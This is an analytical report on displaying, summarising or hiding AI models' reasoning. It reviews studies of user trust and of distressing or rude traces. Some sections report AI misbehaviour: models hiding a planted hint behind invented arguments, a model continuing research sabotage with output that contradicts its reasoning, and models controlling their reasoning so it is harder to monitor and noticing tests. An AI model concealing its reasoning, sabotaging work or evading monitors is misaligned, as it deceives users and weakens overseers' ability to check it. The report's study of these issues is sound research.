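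Anthropic then trained models on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to follow the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in most versions of the test their reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Often it gave a made-up argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, a medical question asks which of four things, including obesity, increases the risk of cancer. The hint points to fish, and the model writes a long case for fish without mentioning the hint. An ordinary reader would be misled about both cancer and how the model works.

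Anthropic acknowledges that these tests were artificial. Real questions rarely come with a planted answer, and the test questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning. On harder tasks, a model may be unable to avoid writing down what it is relying on. To look for evidence of this, Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Faithfulness at first rose by 63% relative to its starting point on one set of questions and 41% on the other, but then levelled off at absolute scores of 28% and 20%. The models date from early 2025, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models.

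A display filter does little about this kind of falsehood. The model that writes the summary works only from the reasoning, so if the reasoning omits the hint, the summary will almost certainly omit it too. Unfaithfulness is therefore a weak reason to replace the reasoning with a summary, though it is a good reason to warn readers that the reasoning is not a reliable record of the model's decision.

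### Illegible reasoning

Some reasoning is unintelligible, so it can't be judged true or false. When the evaluation group METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, it found reasoning made up of fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a plan to write the final code. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, reproduce this passage as an extreme case of what they call language drift, in which a model's language moves away from how people write.

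Drift can also be harder to notice. Sullivan and Koller trained a small Llama model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. Its reasoning stayed in English, but the words no longer referred to the right things, and it came to confuse the price of a dog with the price of grooming the dog. DeepSeek had earlier reported that its R1-Zero model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. Penalising the switching made the text more readable but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also mix languages, so the switching may not count as drift.

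Their explanation is that a reward for correct answers puts no value on readable reasoning. To make this precise, they define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x [ KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

where x is a prompt, z the reasoning, y the answer and P the distribution of text that people would write. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and E_x averages it over prompts. They prove that if training rewards only the answer, drift has no upper limit. Two models that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one reasons in clear English and the other in gibberish. If training instead has the model imitate a fixed collection of examples, drift does have a limit, because a model can't both match the examples and move arbitrarily far from them.

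Sullivan and Koller also prove that for any cap on drift, some looser cap allows a higher reward. They conclude that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. The proof doesn't quite support this, because their definition of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes certain of the right answer to a question people often get wrong has drifted by this measure, however clearly it reasons. They acknowledge this, but reply that if a model wrote the faulty argument a person would write and then gave the right answer, the words of the argument must have changed their meaning. But the model might write a correct argument that few people would have thought of, in plain English. They also leave open how much drift a useful level of reward requires, and it could be very little.

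In their experiments, when a task required an ability the models didn't already have, their reasoning drifted more under training that rewarded only the answer than under imitation. Separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data drifted in different ways. If this holds for the largest models, which developers train on problems at the edge of what they can do, their reasoning may become harder to read as they improve. Illegible text is unlikely to mislead or insult anyone, but it doesn't inform readers either. A summary would help them if the summariser could understand the original.

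### Newer Claude models

Anthropic has since reported a milder version of the same problem in Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model released in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Yet Mythos 5 did about as well as other recent Claude models on a test of whether reasoning reveals how a model solved a problem. The test uses mathematics and physics questions with a limited number of known solutions. When the model answers correctly, a second model checks whether the reasoning mentions one of those solutions. Because the checker is a language model, it may understand jargon that a person would not, so the result is better evidence that automated monitors can follow the reasoning than that ordinary readers can.

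The newer cards also suggest that the finding of zero distress in 2025 depended on the prompts. Anthropic saw elevated frustration early in the training of Mythos 5, with outbursts that were more abrupt and overt than those of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. The outbursts became less frequent as training went on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the new model expressed distress slightly less often than other recent models during the later stages of training. In deployment, nearly all of its negative emotion came from failing at a task. These findings concern what the models expressed generally, not only in their reasoning, but they indicate that an audit should look for upsetting text in long, difficult tasks that go badly.

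A more serious case has also appeared of a model's reasoning revealing something that its answer hides. A forum post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, reproduces a test of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Testers gave models a partly completed task that already contained small actions undermining a research project. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When it did so, it was also much more likely than the other models to produce output that didn't match its reasoning. In such cases, reading the reasoning can reveal sabotage that isn't apparent from the output alone.

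Audits like these work only if models don't tailor their reasoning to whoever may be reading it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their reasoning, which was reassuring, but this is no longer true of the strongest Claude models. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 instructions about what its reasoning should contain, such as a word to avoid. Mythos 5 complied 64% of the time, compared with 78% for Mythos Preview and 30% for Opus 4.8. The institute used questions from OpenAI's own test but wrote a better prompt, which made a large difference for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. It concluded that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 would be harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but judged it about as easy to monitor as Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. In September, Anthropic ranked Mythos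 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling their reasoning.

A model that can control its reasoning on request doesn't necessarily do so unprompted, but recent models also seem more alert to possible tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If its staff repeated the 2025 audit on such a model, using prompts from a test collection, a low count would be weaker evidence than it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A sample of reasoning from live conversations would be more convincing, particularly if people also read some of the conversations the classifier had passed.

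## Experiments on whether visible reasoning misleads readers

Wrong steps in a model's reasoning mislead only readers who believe them. Several research groups have tested this by showing people different amounts of an AI's reasoning as it helped them answer questions. They fairly consistently find that visible reasoning makes people trust the AI more. It is much less clear whether seeing the reasoning makes people worse at telling good answers from bad ones, and some papers claim more than their data support.

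The leading American companies hide raw reasoning, so the researchers used open-weight models, summaries, or short texts written for the experiment. This limits how far the results apply to any particular product. None of these experiments tested hostile reasoning, so the results apply only to false and unfinished reasoning.

### Trust, calibration and discrimination

Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. A rise in trust isn't necessarily overreliance, because people may be right to trust a reliable system more. Calibration and discrimination matter more than the level of trust. A reader is well calibrated if their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence are correct. A reader discriminates well if they accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

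Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A reader who sees only the answers accepts 30 of the right ones and 25 of the wrong ones, so they judge 55 answers correctly (30 accepted and 25 rejected). When the reader also sees the reasoning, they accept 40 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones. Their trust has risen, because they now accept 75 answers instead of 55. Their discrimination, the gap between the rates at which they accept right and wrong answers, is still 10 percentage points (60% and 50% before, 80% and 70% now), and they still judge only 55 answers correctly (40 accepted and 15 rejected). If their average confidence in these judgements also rose from 60% to 80%, their calibration got worse, because they went from 5 points overconfident to 25.

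The harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it got 90 of the 100 questions right and the reader's acceptance rates changed in the same way, the number of correct judgements would rise from 59 to 75, although the reader would accept seven wrong answers instead of five. Several of the experiments made the AI wrong half the time, because studying how people respond to errors requires many errors. This is a sensible way to measure how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but current models are right far more often on everyday questions, so the results are a poor guide to how much harm visible reasoning does in ordinary use.

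### Full reasoning, a summary or neither

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of full reasoning with a summary. The researchers recruited 570 people in the United States and analysed results from 559 after exclusions. Participants solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with an AI chat window beside each problem. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI scored five out of ten.

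One group saw only the AI's answer. Another saw its full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer. The third group saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer. Everyone had to consult the AI at least once per problem and could then ask it anything. They rated their confidence in each of their own answers, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

| | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary |
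|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average confidence in own answers | 80.7% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

Neither full reasoning nor summaries raised scores, though Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both would. People who saw the full reasoning solved about 0.7 fewer problems than those who saw only answers, a difference too large to attribute to chance. People who saw summaries did about as well as the answer-only group. Both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about 0.2 points on the five-point scale and made people rate the chat as more interesting.

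The drop in scores is hard to interpret because the full-reasoning group used a different model. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its raw reasoning, so this group got gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, so a difference in accuracy doesn't explain the drop. But the models may have made different mistakes or argued for them differently. No group saw gpt-oss-20b's answers without the reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading the reasoning from the effect of using this model.

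The groups also differed in the button, which Fernandes and colleagues included to make people think before they saw the AI's answer. They argue that this should have helped, so the true harm from full reasoning may be larger than they measured. That is plausible, but anyone who didn't press the button would have missed the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones. The setup also differs from ChatGPT's, where the answer always appears and the reader can choose whether to open the reasoning.

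The comparison between answers alone and summaries has neither problem, since both groups used GPT-5 and nobody had to press a button. People who saw summaries trusted the AI more but did no better. I think this is the paper's firmest result, and it concerns the summaries that companies now show in place of raw reasoning.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that people who saw full reasoning overestimated their own performance the most. This mostly restates that group's lower scores, since all three groups guessed that they had solved about eight problems. Average confidence was also almost the same across the groups, so reading the reasoning didn't alert people that they were doing worse.

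Self-assessment was poor in every group. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of problems, cᵢ is the person's confidence on problem i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 if their answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who set the confidence slider to 50% for every problem would score 0.25, and all three groups did worse than that on average. People did tend to be slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, confidence was higher for the right answer about 56% of the time with full reasoning and 59% in the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

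Participants' comments suggest that the full-reasoning group scored lower partly because more of them copied the AI. About 35% said they mainly took their answers from it, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. Copying every answer would have produced an average score of 5, so more copying would pull a group's average down towards 5. Only 21% of the full-reasoning group and 29% of the summary group described working out an answer first and then comparing it with the AI's. One in ten of those who saw full reasoning found it a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. Fernandes and colleagues write that the full-reasoning group scored at the AI's level, but by their own statistical test the group's average of 5.46 was reliably higher than the AI's.

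### Accepting right and wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge an AI's answers, whereas Fernandes and colleagues scored people's own answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates and gave each eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek's R1 model had answered four of the eight problems correctly, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

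Each person saw R1's answer either alone or with one of four additions: R1's raw reasoning, a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it. The last column below is the difference between the two acceptance rates, a simple measure of discrimination.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap in points |
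|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusions that raw reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments help people tell the difference. Raw reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. False trust, which they measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% for people who saw only answers and 41.9% for those who saw raw reasoning. Summaries also did better than bare answers on both counts.

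A more defensible conclusion is that raw reasoning didn't help people catch errors. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers when they saw it. Two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but that drop was only about 7 points and may be due to chance. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements, so two displays need to differ by roughly 14 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise in acceptance of right answers with raw reasoning was only just larger than that.

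A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer obscure factual questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The explanations were supporting details the chatbot gave after its answer, so they were tidier than raw reasoning. Without links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Even without explanations, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

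The explanations increased overreliance, but they increased justified reliance by more. Participants' overall accuracy rose from about 44.5% to 47.7%.

### Knowledge that the model lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether visible reasoning makes people neglect relevant knowledge that the AI lacks. They had 752 people play hiring managers. For each candidate, participants saw ratings for education and experience, made a decision, and then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise their decision. After the first 20 candidates, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

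In this second half, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a brief version of its reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a longer one. The personality rating made all three groups more accurate, but it helped less when the reasoning was visible. Accuracy rose by 18.2 points between the two halves for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the brief version and 15.0 for those who saw the longer one.

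Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning crowded out what people knew. But part of the difference may come from the first half, when people had no extra information and were wise to rely on the AI. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in that half, and a group that starts from a higher level will show a smaller improvement even if it ends up just as accurate. The agreement rates are better evidence, because they show people deferring more to a system they knew was missing the most important fact. The effect is modest, since even with the longer reasoning, people kept more than four fifths of the benefit of their extra knowledge.

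The participants read summaries rather than raw reasoning. The researchers had a model streamline Gemini's reasoning to imitate what ChatGPT and Gemini show their users, and made the brief version by keeping only the first of three lines of argument. The result is therefore at most a reason to hide summaries. It also suggests that shortening the text won't solve the problem, since the brief version raised agreement about as much as the longer one.

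The experiment by Palod and colleagues provides weak evidence of the same effect with raw text. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, those who saw only the AI's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those who also saw raw reasoning and 79.2% for those who saw a summary. Among people who said they couldn't solve the problem, raw reasoning raised accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. These are subgroups of an already small experiment. Still, it makes sense that a long argument would help people who have no other basis for judging the answer and distract people who already know it.

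### Errors that readers miss

How well readers can protect themselves from flawed reasoning depends partly on the kind of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 online workers one AI judgement about whether the behaviour in a scenario, a picture with a short text, was morally acceptable. The researchers took sound reasoning by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret images, and planted a single flaw in some of the reasoning texts. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error.

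| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing a necessary step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradicts itself | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Contains an invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Participants in Park and colleagues' study were not especially trusting, although the paper warns that explanations can foster blind trust. The average rating was below the middle of the scale even for sound reasoning, and it fell by about a point when the reasoning contained a contradiction or a fabrication. The result for missing steps is more worrying, because most readers didn't notice them and they were the most common flaw when the researchers examined the reasoning of six real models. This also matters for summaries, which necessarily leave things out, since readers seem to be bad at noticing omissions.

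Adding confident words such as "definitely" and "clear" also lowered the odds that a participant would report an error by roughly two fifths compared with a neutral tone, while trust and agreement hardly changed. In ordinary use, people may notice fewer errors than these detection rates suggest, because the question about errors prompted participants to look for them. Readers might do better on factual questions, since the researchers chose moral ones partly because their answers are hard to check.

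Neater presentation doesn't necessarily help people find mistakes. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes and showed them reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats. Readers of a plain chain of steps found the planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in sound reasoning 7.7% of the time. When the reasoning set out a plan and then followed it, they found the error only 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms 19.2% of the time. When it broke the problem into smaller ones, they found the error 90.5% of the time but raised the most false alarms (20.8%). The plan was still the most popular format, with 26% of the votes against 22% for the plain chain.

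In this study, plain reasoning helped people evaluate an AI's output a good deal, but the formats people liked weren't always the ones that helped them. The samples were very small, however. Each participant judged each format once in the error test, and only some of the texts contained an error, so each false-alarm rate probably rests on about 25 judgements. A rate of 7.7% fits 2 out of 26, and 20.8% fits 5 out of 24. At about four steps long, the texts were also plain and much shorter than the thousands of words a reasoning model may write.

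A reader who spots an error in an AI's reasoning can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check simple factual claims with an AI's help. Each person saw six answers with reasoning, and half of the reasoning contained a planted flaw. People accepted 94% of the answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The second figure may not reflect carelessness, because in the example that Sun and colleagues print, the answer is correct in both versions. The AI says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed reasoning first places Miami in California. A careful reader who rejected the answer because of this error would have been wrong.

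The experiment had no group that saw answers without reasoning, so it can't show whether the reasoning helped or harmed people overall. It compared reasoning that appeared immediately, after a delay, or when the reader pressed a button, and found no significant difference. With 22 or 23 people in each group, it could have detected only a large difference.

### Does rough text warn readers?

A summary of a model's reasoning may leave out its doubts and false starts. If these are more common when the model is wrong, removing them deprives readers of a warning.

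Kim and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that visible faults can protect people. Three of their twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, the chatbot claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

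The researchers didn't plant the contradictions, so people may have had other reasons to doubt those three answers. Seven in ten still accepted the answers, although the contradictions were in short paragraphs that needed no special knowledge. People who saw no explanation agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time, averaged over the versions with and without links, so those who saw a contradictory explanation did only slightly better. The difference was larger when compared with consistent explanations, which persuaded more people.

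Expressions of doubt also make readers more cautious. In an experiment by Sun and colleagues, people accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a confident sentence, 84% when it ended with a hesitant one, and 91% when it ended with neither. Some participants said they liked to see the AI correct itself.

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who found R1's raw reasoning helpful accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. R1's reasoning may have been less convincing when R1 was wrong, and readers may have noticed. But the researchers asked about helpfulness after people gave their verdict, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

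Doubt is a useful warning only if it appears more often before wrong answers than before right ones. Palod and colleagues give an example in which R1 solves a difficult integral correctly but repeatedly questions its own method ("But wait: Is that property always valid?"). GPT-4o-mini's summary leaves these doubts out. A reader who took them as a sign of error would have rejected a correct answer, so in this case the summary gives the better impression. The confident and hesitant sentences that Sun and colleagues added were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, but they still changed readers' acceptance by 12 points.

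Rough text may warn readers better than polished text. To settle this, researchers would need to show people the same reasoning in two versions, one raw and one with the doubts edited out, for both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues come closest, because their summaries came from the same raw reasoning that other participants read. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with the raw text and 56.2% with the summary, a difference that could easily be chance. Fernandes and colleagues got results in the opposite direction, but they compared one model's reasoning with a summary from another. Nobody has shown that summaries protect readers from false or unfinished reasoning.

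Raw reasoning is harder to read. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two interactive displays that group the steps into labelled phases, summarise each phase and let readers open the original text. The 18 participants understood the model's approach more accurately and with less effort when they used the displays. Readers who understand an argument can still misjudge whether its conclusion is true, and the popularity of the less effective formats that Lim and colleagues tested is a reason for caution. But the displays show that a company can make reasoning easier to follow while keeping all of it available.

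### Helping readers check the answer

There may be better ways to reduce overreliance than hiding the reasoning. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources reduced overreliance, which explanations failed to do. When there was no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When an explanation accompanied the links, agreement with wrong answers rose again to 76.9%.

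Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for their own view before showing them the AI's reasoning. This is sensible but may not be enough. The hiring managers in the experiment by Chen and colleagues always had to decide for themselves first, and they still deferred more to the AI when they could see its reasoning. A link gives readers evidence from outside the conversation, which neither their own first guess nor the model's reasoning can provide.

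## Reports and studies of hostile or upsetting reasoning

An insult can hurt a reader even if it doesn't mislead them, but no published study appears to have measured whether real raw reasoning distresses the people who read it. The available evidence is limited to an experiment on a much gentler kind of display, tests of how often models express distress, and a handful of cases that users and journalists have described in public.

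### Visible thinking in talks about personal problems

The closest experiment is in *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), which asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. The chatbot answered each with a short suggestion. Before the suggestion, one group saw a panel of "thinking" with promises of empathy and emotional support, another saw a panel with promises of reliable, expert guidance, and a third saw no thinking. The chatbot followed the same instructions for writing suggestions in all three groups.

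Participants then rated the chatbot. The empathy and trust scores run from 0 to 100 and the others from 1 to 7.

| | No thinking | Emotional thinking | Expert thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy | 45.8 | 55.6 | 52.2 |
| Understanding and trust | 61.7 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| Warmth | 4.01 | 4.71 | 4.22 |
| Competence | 5.19 | 5.29 | 5.58 |
| Treated me with respect | 5.26 | 5.51 | 5.49 |
| Would want to talk to it again | 3.79 | 4.36 | 4.24 |

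The chatbot seemed less warm and less empathetic without thinking only when compared with the emotional version. The expert version scored higher than the version without thinking on understanding and trust. The differences in competence, respect and willingness to return could all be due to chance.

These panels had little in common with raw reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote them as instructed, in one or two sentences about the chatbot's values, and they stayed on screen for five seconds before the answer appeared. Real reasoning is usually much longer, and nobody has instructed the model to make it kind. So the result shows roughly that a chatbot seems kinder when it first says it intends to be kind. The pause may also have helped, since many participants took it as a sign of effort.

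The expert version is more relevant here because Anthropic warned in 2025 that Claude's raw reasoning would sound detached. Its impersonal statements about "the user" did not make the chatbot seem colder or less respectful than showing no thinking. Some people who saw this version said they felt "dismissed", and one felt silly for having shared the problem. But people who saw no thinking also complained that the chatbot took no interest in them, so its terse suggestions may have caused these reactions. A few people who saw the emotional version found the thinking patronising or fake.

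Cox and colleagues asked participants open-ended questions about how the chatbot made them feel, but did not use a scale to measure mood or distress. They also did not show participants any hostile sentences.

### Rude summaries

In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Thought Summaries are often rude* (2025), the programmer Davey described asking Google's model what the capital of France is. One reasoning summary included the remark "Seriously? That's basic geography." Another described a question about how many eggs are in a dozen as "incredibly basic". Davey was amused, but thought that nobody could show such unpredictable text to customers.

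The rude text was a summary, and the raw reasoning may not have been rude. Davey wrote that Gemini's raw text didn't look like this, and another user in the discussion had seen the rudeness only in summaries, never in the "actual raw thoughts". Another reply claimed that a side-by-side comparison had shown the summaries to be misleading, but did not include the comparison. If these users were right, the summariser added the hostility. That is plausible, because a summariser that writes in a chatty first person has to invent some of the personality. But the only evidence is what a few forum members said, and only Google could check it properly.

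Another member ran Davey's prompt three times and saw nothing rude. This is weak evidence against the report, because even if one run in twenty produced something rude, three runs would all produce nothing rude about 86% of the time. The user who had also seen rude summaries said they didn't appear very often.

Case reports like this one can show that something happens, but not how often, because people post the startling outputs and not the hundreds of dull ones. They provide almost as little evidence about harm. Davey's post shows only that one programmer laughed at being patronised about France.

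### Jealousy and self-loathing

In December 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a Gemini thinking trace from a user who had shown the model another AI's comments on its code. The trace begins "Oh, so we're seeing other people now?" and includes a guess that the other AI is Claude, because the comments are "too smugly accurate to be ChatGPT". Most of the scorn is directed at the other AI, though the trace also describes one of its suggestions as good. Google normally showed only summaries by then, so the tone may have come from a summariser here too.

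CryptoSlate's *This viral “Gemini meltdown” reveals a specific illusion in AI code* describes a similar test, which produced a calm plan for improving the answer. The article concludes that the tone of the model's reasoning always follows the framing of the prompt. This may well be true, but the test used a different question and critique, and two conversations can't establish a rule.

In a more disturbing case, a user left Gemini alone to fix a bug in a programming project. According to PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'*, the user returned to a log in which the model had failed more than 20 times, called itself a fool and a broken man, predicted a stroke, and written "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. The user titled the post "I am actually terrified", the strongest reaction in any of these reports, though it may have been partly a joke. AI Incident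 Database's *Incident 1173* records similar complaints between June and August 2025. A Google manager called the behaviour an "annoying infinite looping bug", and Windows Central reported that Google DeepMind had made updates while it worked on a permanent fix.

The model wrote this text as a running commentary in its log and code comments, so hiding its raw reasoning would not have kept the text from the user.

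In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured how often models express frustration, which case reports don't show. They gave nine models tasks, including impossible number puzzles, and rejected every answer. Another model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 meant strong negative emotion, such as "Why is my brain struggling?" Over 70% of eight-turn conversations with Google's open-weight Gemma 27B reached a score of 5, compared with under 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

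The scores depended heavily on pressure, which fits the absence of distress in Anthropic's 2025 audit of ordinary prompts. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and with prompts taken from real users, no model reached 5 before the third turn. The developer's training also affected the scores. Gemma expressed about as much frustration as two rival families before the training stage that turns a model into an assistant, but that stage raised Gemma's level and lowered theirs. Soligo and colleagues cut Gemma's high-scoring responses from 35% to 0.3% with further training on 280 pairs of responses, each containing one frustrated and one calm response. The Gemini reports therefore look like instances of a real tendency in one company's models that a developer can train away. But the scores describe the models' responses, and the researchers did not ask how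 a person would feel reading them.

In the summer of 2026, a glitch led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to write imitation "thinking" in its answers, some of it despairing. In *What Claude saw below*, Nicholls, a researcher who studies delusions linked to chatbots, describes deliberately producing several hundred of these responses. One contained a plea for help addressed to Nicholls by name. Nicholls understood it as fiction but still felt its moral pressure, and hesitated to go on after another such response. Continuing was easier because the responses contradicted one another, so none seemed to be the model's true voice. A user who saw only one would not have that reassurance. The text was not Claude's real reasoning, but Nicholls's reaction suggests that a plea for help can affect even readers who know how a model works.

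### Cold remarks about the reader

A remark about the reader's sanity is harder to laugh off than an insult about geography, and Fitzgerald describes something close to one in *The Long Conversation Problem*. During long conversations, Claude's visible thinking included reminders to avoid praise, look for flaws in the user's ideas, and watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Fitzgerald calls the psychological impact "immediate and devastating" but does not measure it, and the one user quoted complains that the reminders are annoying.

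Anthropic had inserted the reminders as instructions, so the case is little evidence of what models think of their users without such instructions. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because someone who has had a psychotic episode could be badly shaken to read that the software is checking for another. Fitzgerald wants such mechanisms hidden. That would spare users the text, but Claude would still become cooler towards them, and they could no longer see why.

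In the best-documented case of real raw reasoning about a troubled user, the user responded well to it. In February 2025 the BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'* reported on a woman in Hubei province who had asked DeepSeek whether she told friends and family too much about her feelings. The app displayed its R1 model's reasoning, which suggested that her view of herself might come from a deep desire for approval and included a note that the answer should be practical and empathetic. She wrote that the thought process moved her so much that she cried.

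Another reader might have taken the same passage as an amateur diagnosis. The BBC was writing about people who had found comfort in the app, so her reaction may not be typical. But it shows that a user can welcome candid speculation about themselves, even when asking for emotional help. Some people want bluntness for practical reasons. The user who began *Massive Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum about the loss of Gemini's raw reasoning, valued the reasoning because it pointed out flaws that the more polite final answer left out.

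### Annoyance, offence and clinical harm

There is good evidence that users get annoyed. Programmers found Gemini's summaries useless, Claude users grew tired of the reminders, and one participant in the experiment by Cox and colleagues was irritated by the wait. Some users are very likely offended, in the sense of feeling insulted or belittled, but the only evidence is a few comments and Fitzgerald's essay. None of these reports documents clinical harm, meaning that displayed reasoning made someone mentally ill, worsened an existing mental illness or led someone to hurt themselves.

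The documented cases of clinical harm linked to chatbots concern what the chatbot told the user. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls et al., 2026) cites psychiatric hospitalisations and several deaths linked to extended use, along with lawsuits alleging that models validated delusions and cut users off from support. The alleged fault is too much agreement, built up over a long conversation. Filtering cold remarks out of the reasoning would not address that. It might even remove something useful if the reasoning expresses doubt about a user's belief but the answer goes along with it. Seeing that doubt could lead some users to question the belief and make others more suspicious, and nobody has tested which is more common.

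Testing whether unedited reasoning distresses healthy adults would be fairly simple. Researchers could have a model answer all participants' own questions in the same way, show half of them the reasoning as well, and measure everyone's mood before and after. It would be much harder to do this ethically with the people who most need protection.

### The most vulnerable readers

In *The Agony of Opacity*, Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2026) draw on clinical research to argue that distress makes people quicker to see threats, to read neutral information as negative or as being about them, and to jump to conclusions. It may also make them more likely to accept new information as fact, particularly from an apparent authority. Someone in acute distress might therefore take a guess in the reasoning, such as "maybe the user is exaggerating", as the model's conclusion, while a calm reader can treat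 it as a passing thought.

Pendse and colleagues warn against presenting reasoning as authoritative to vulnerable users, but they don't argue for hiding it. They think that not knowing how a chatbot arrives at its responses adds to these users' distress, so vulnerable people need better explanations than other users do. They want interfaces that explain the limits of the chatbot's support and encourage people to reflect on what they read. Their argument is persuasive, but it is extrapolated from research on distress in general, and they report no test with reasoning text. Their example of chatbots viciously insulting people with body dysmorphia who had asked for a verdict on their looks also concerns answers rather than reasoning.

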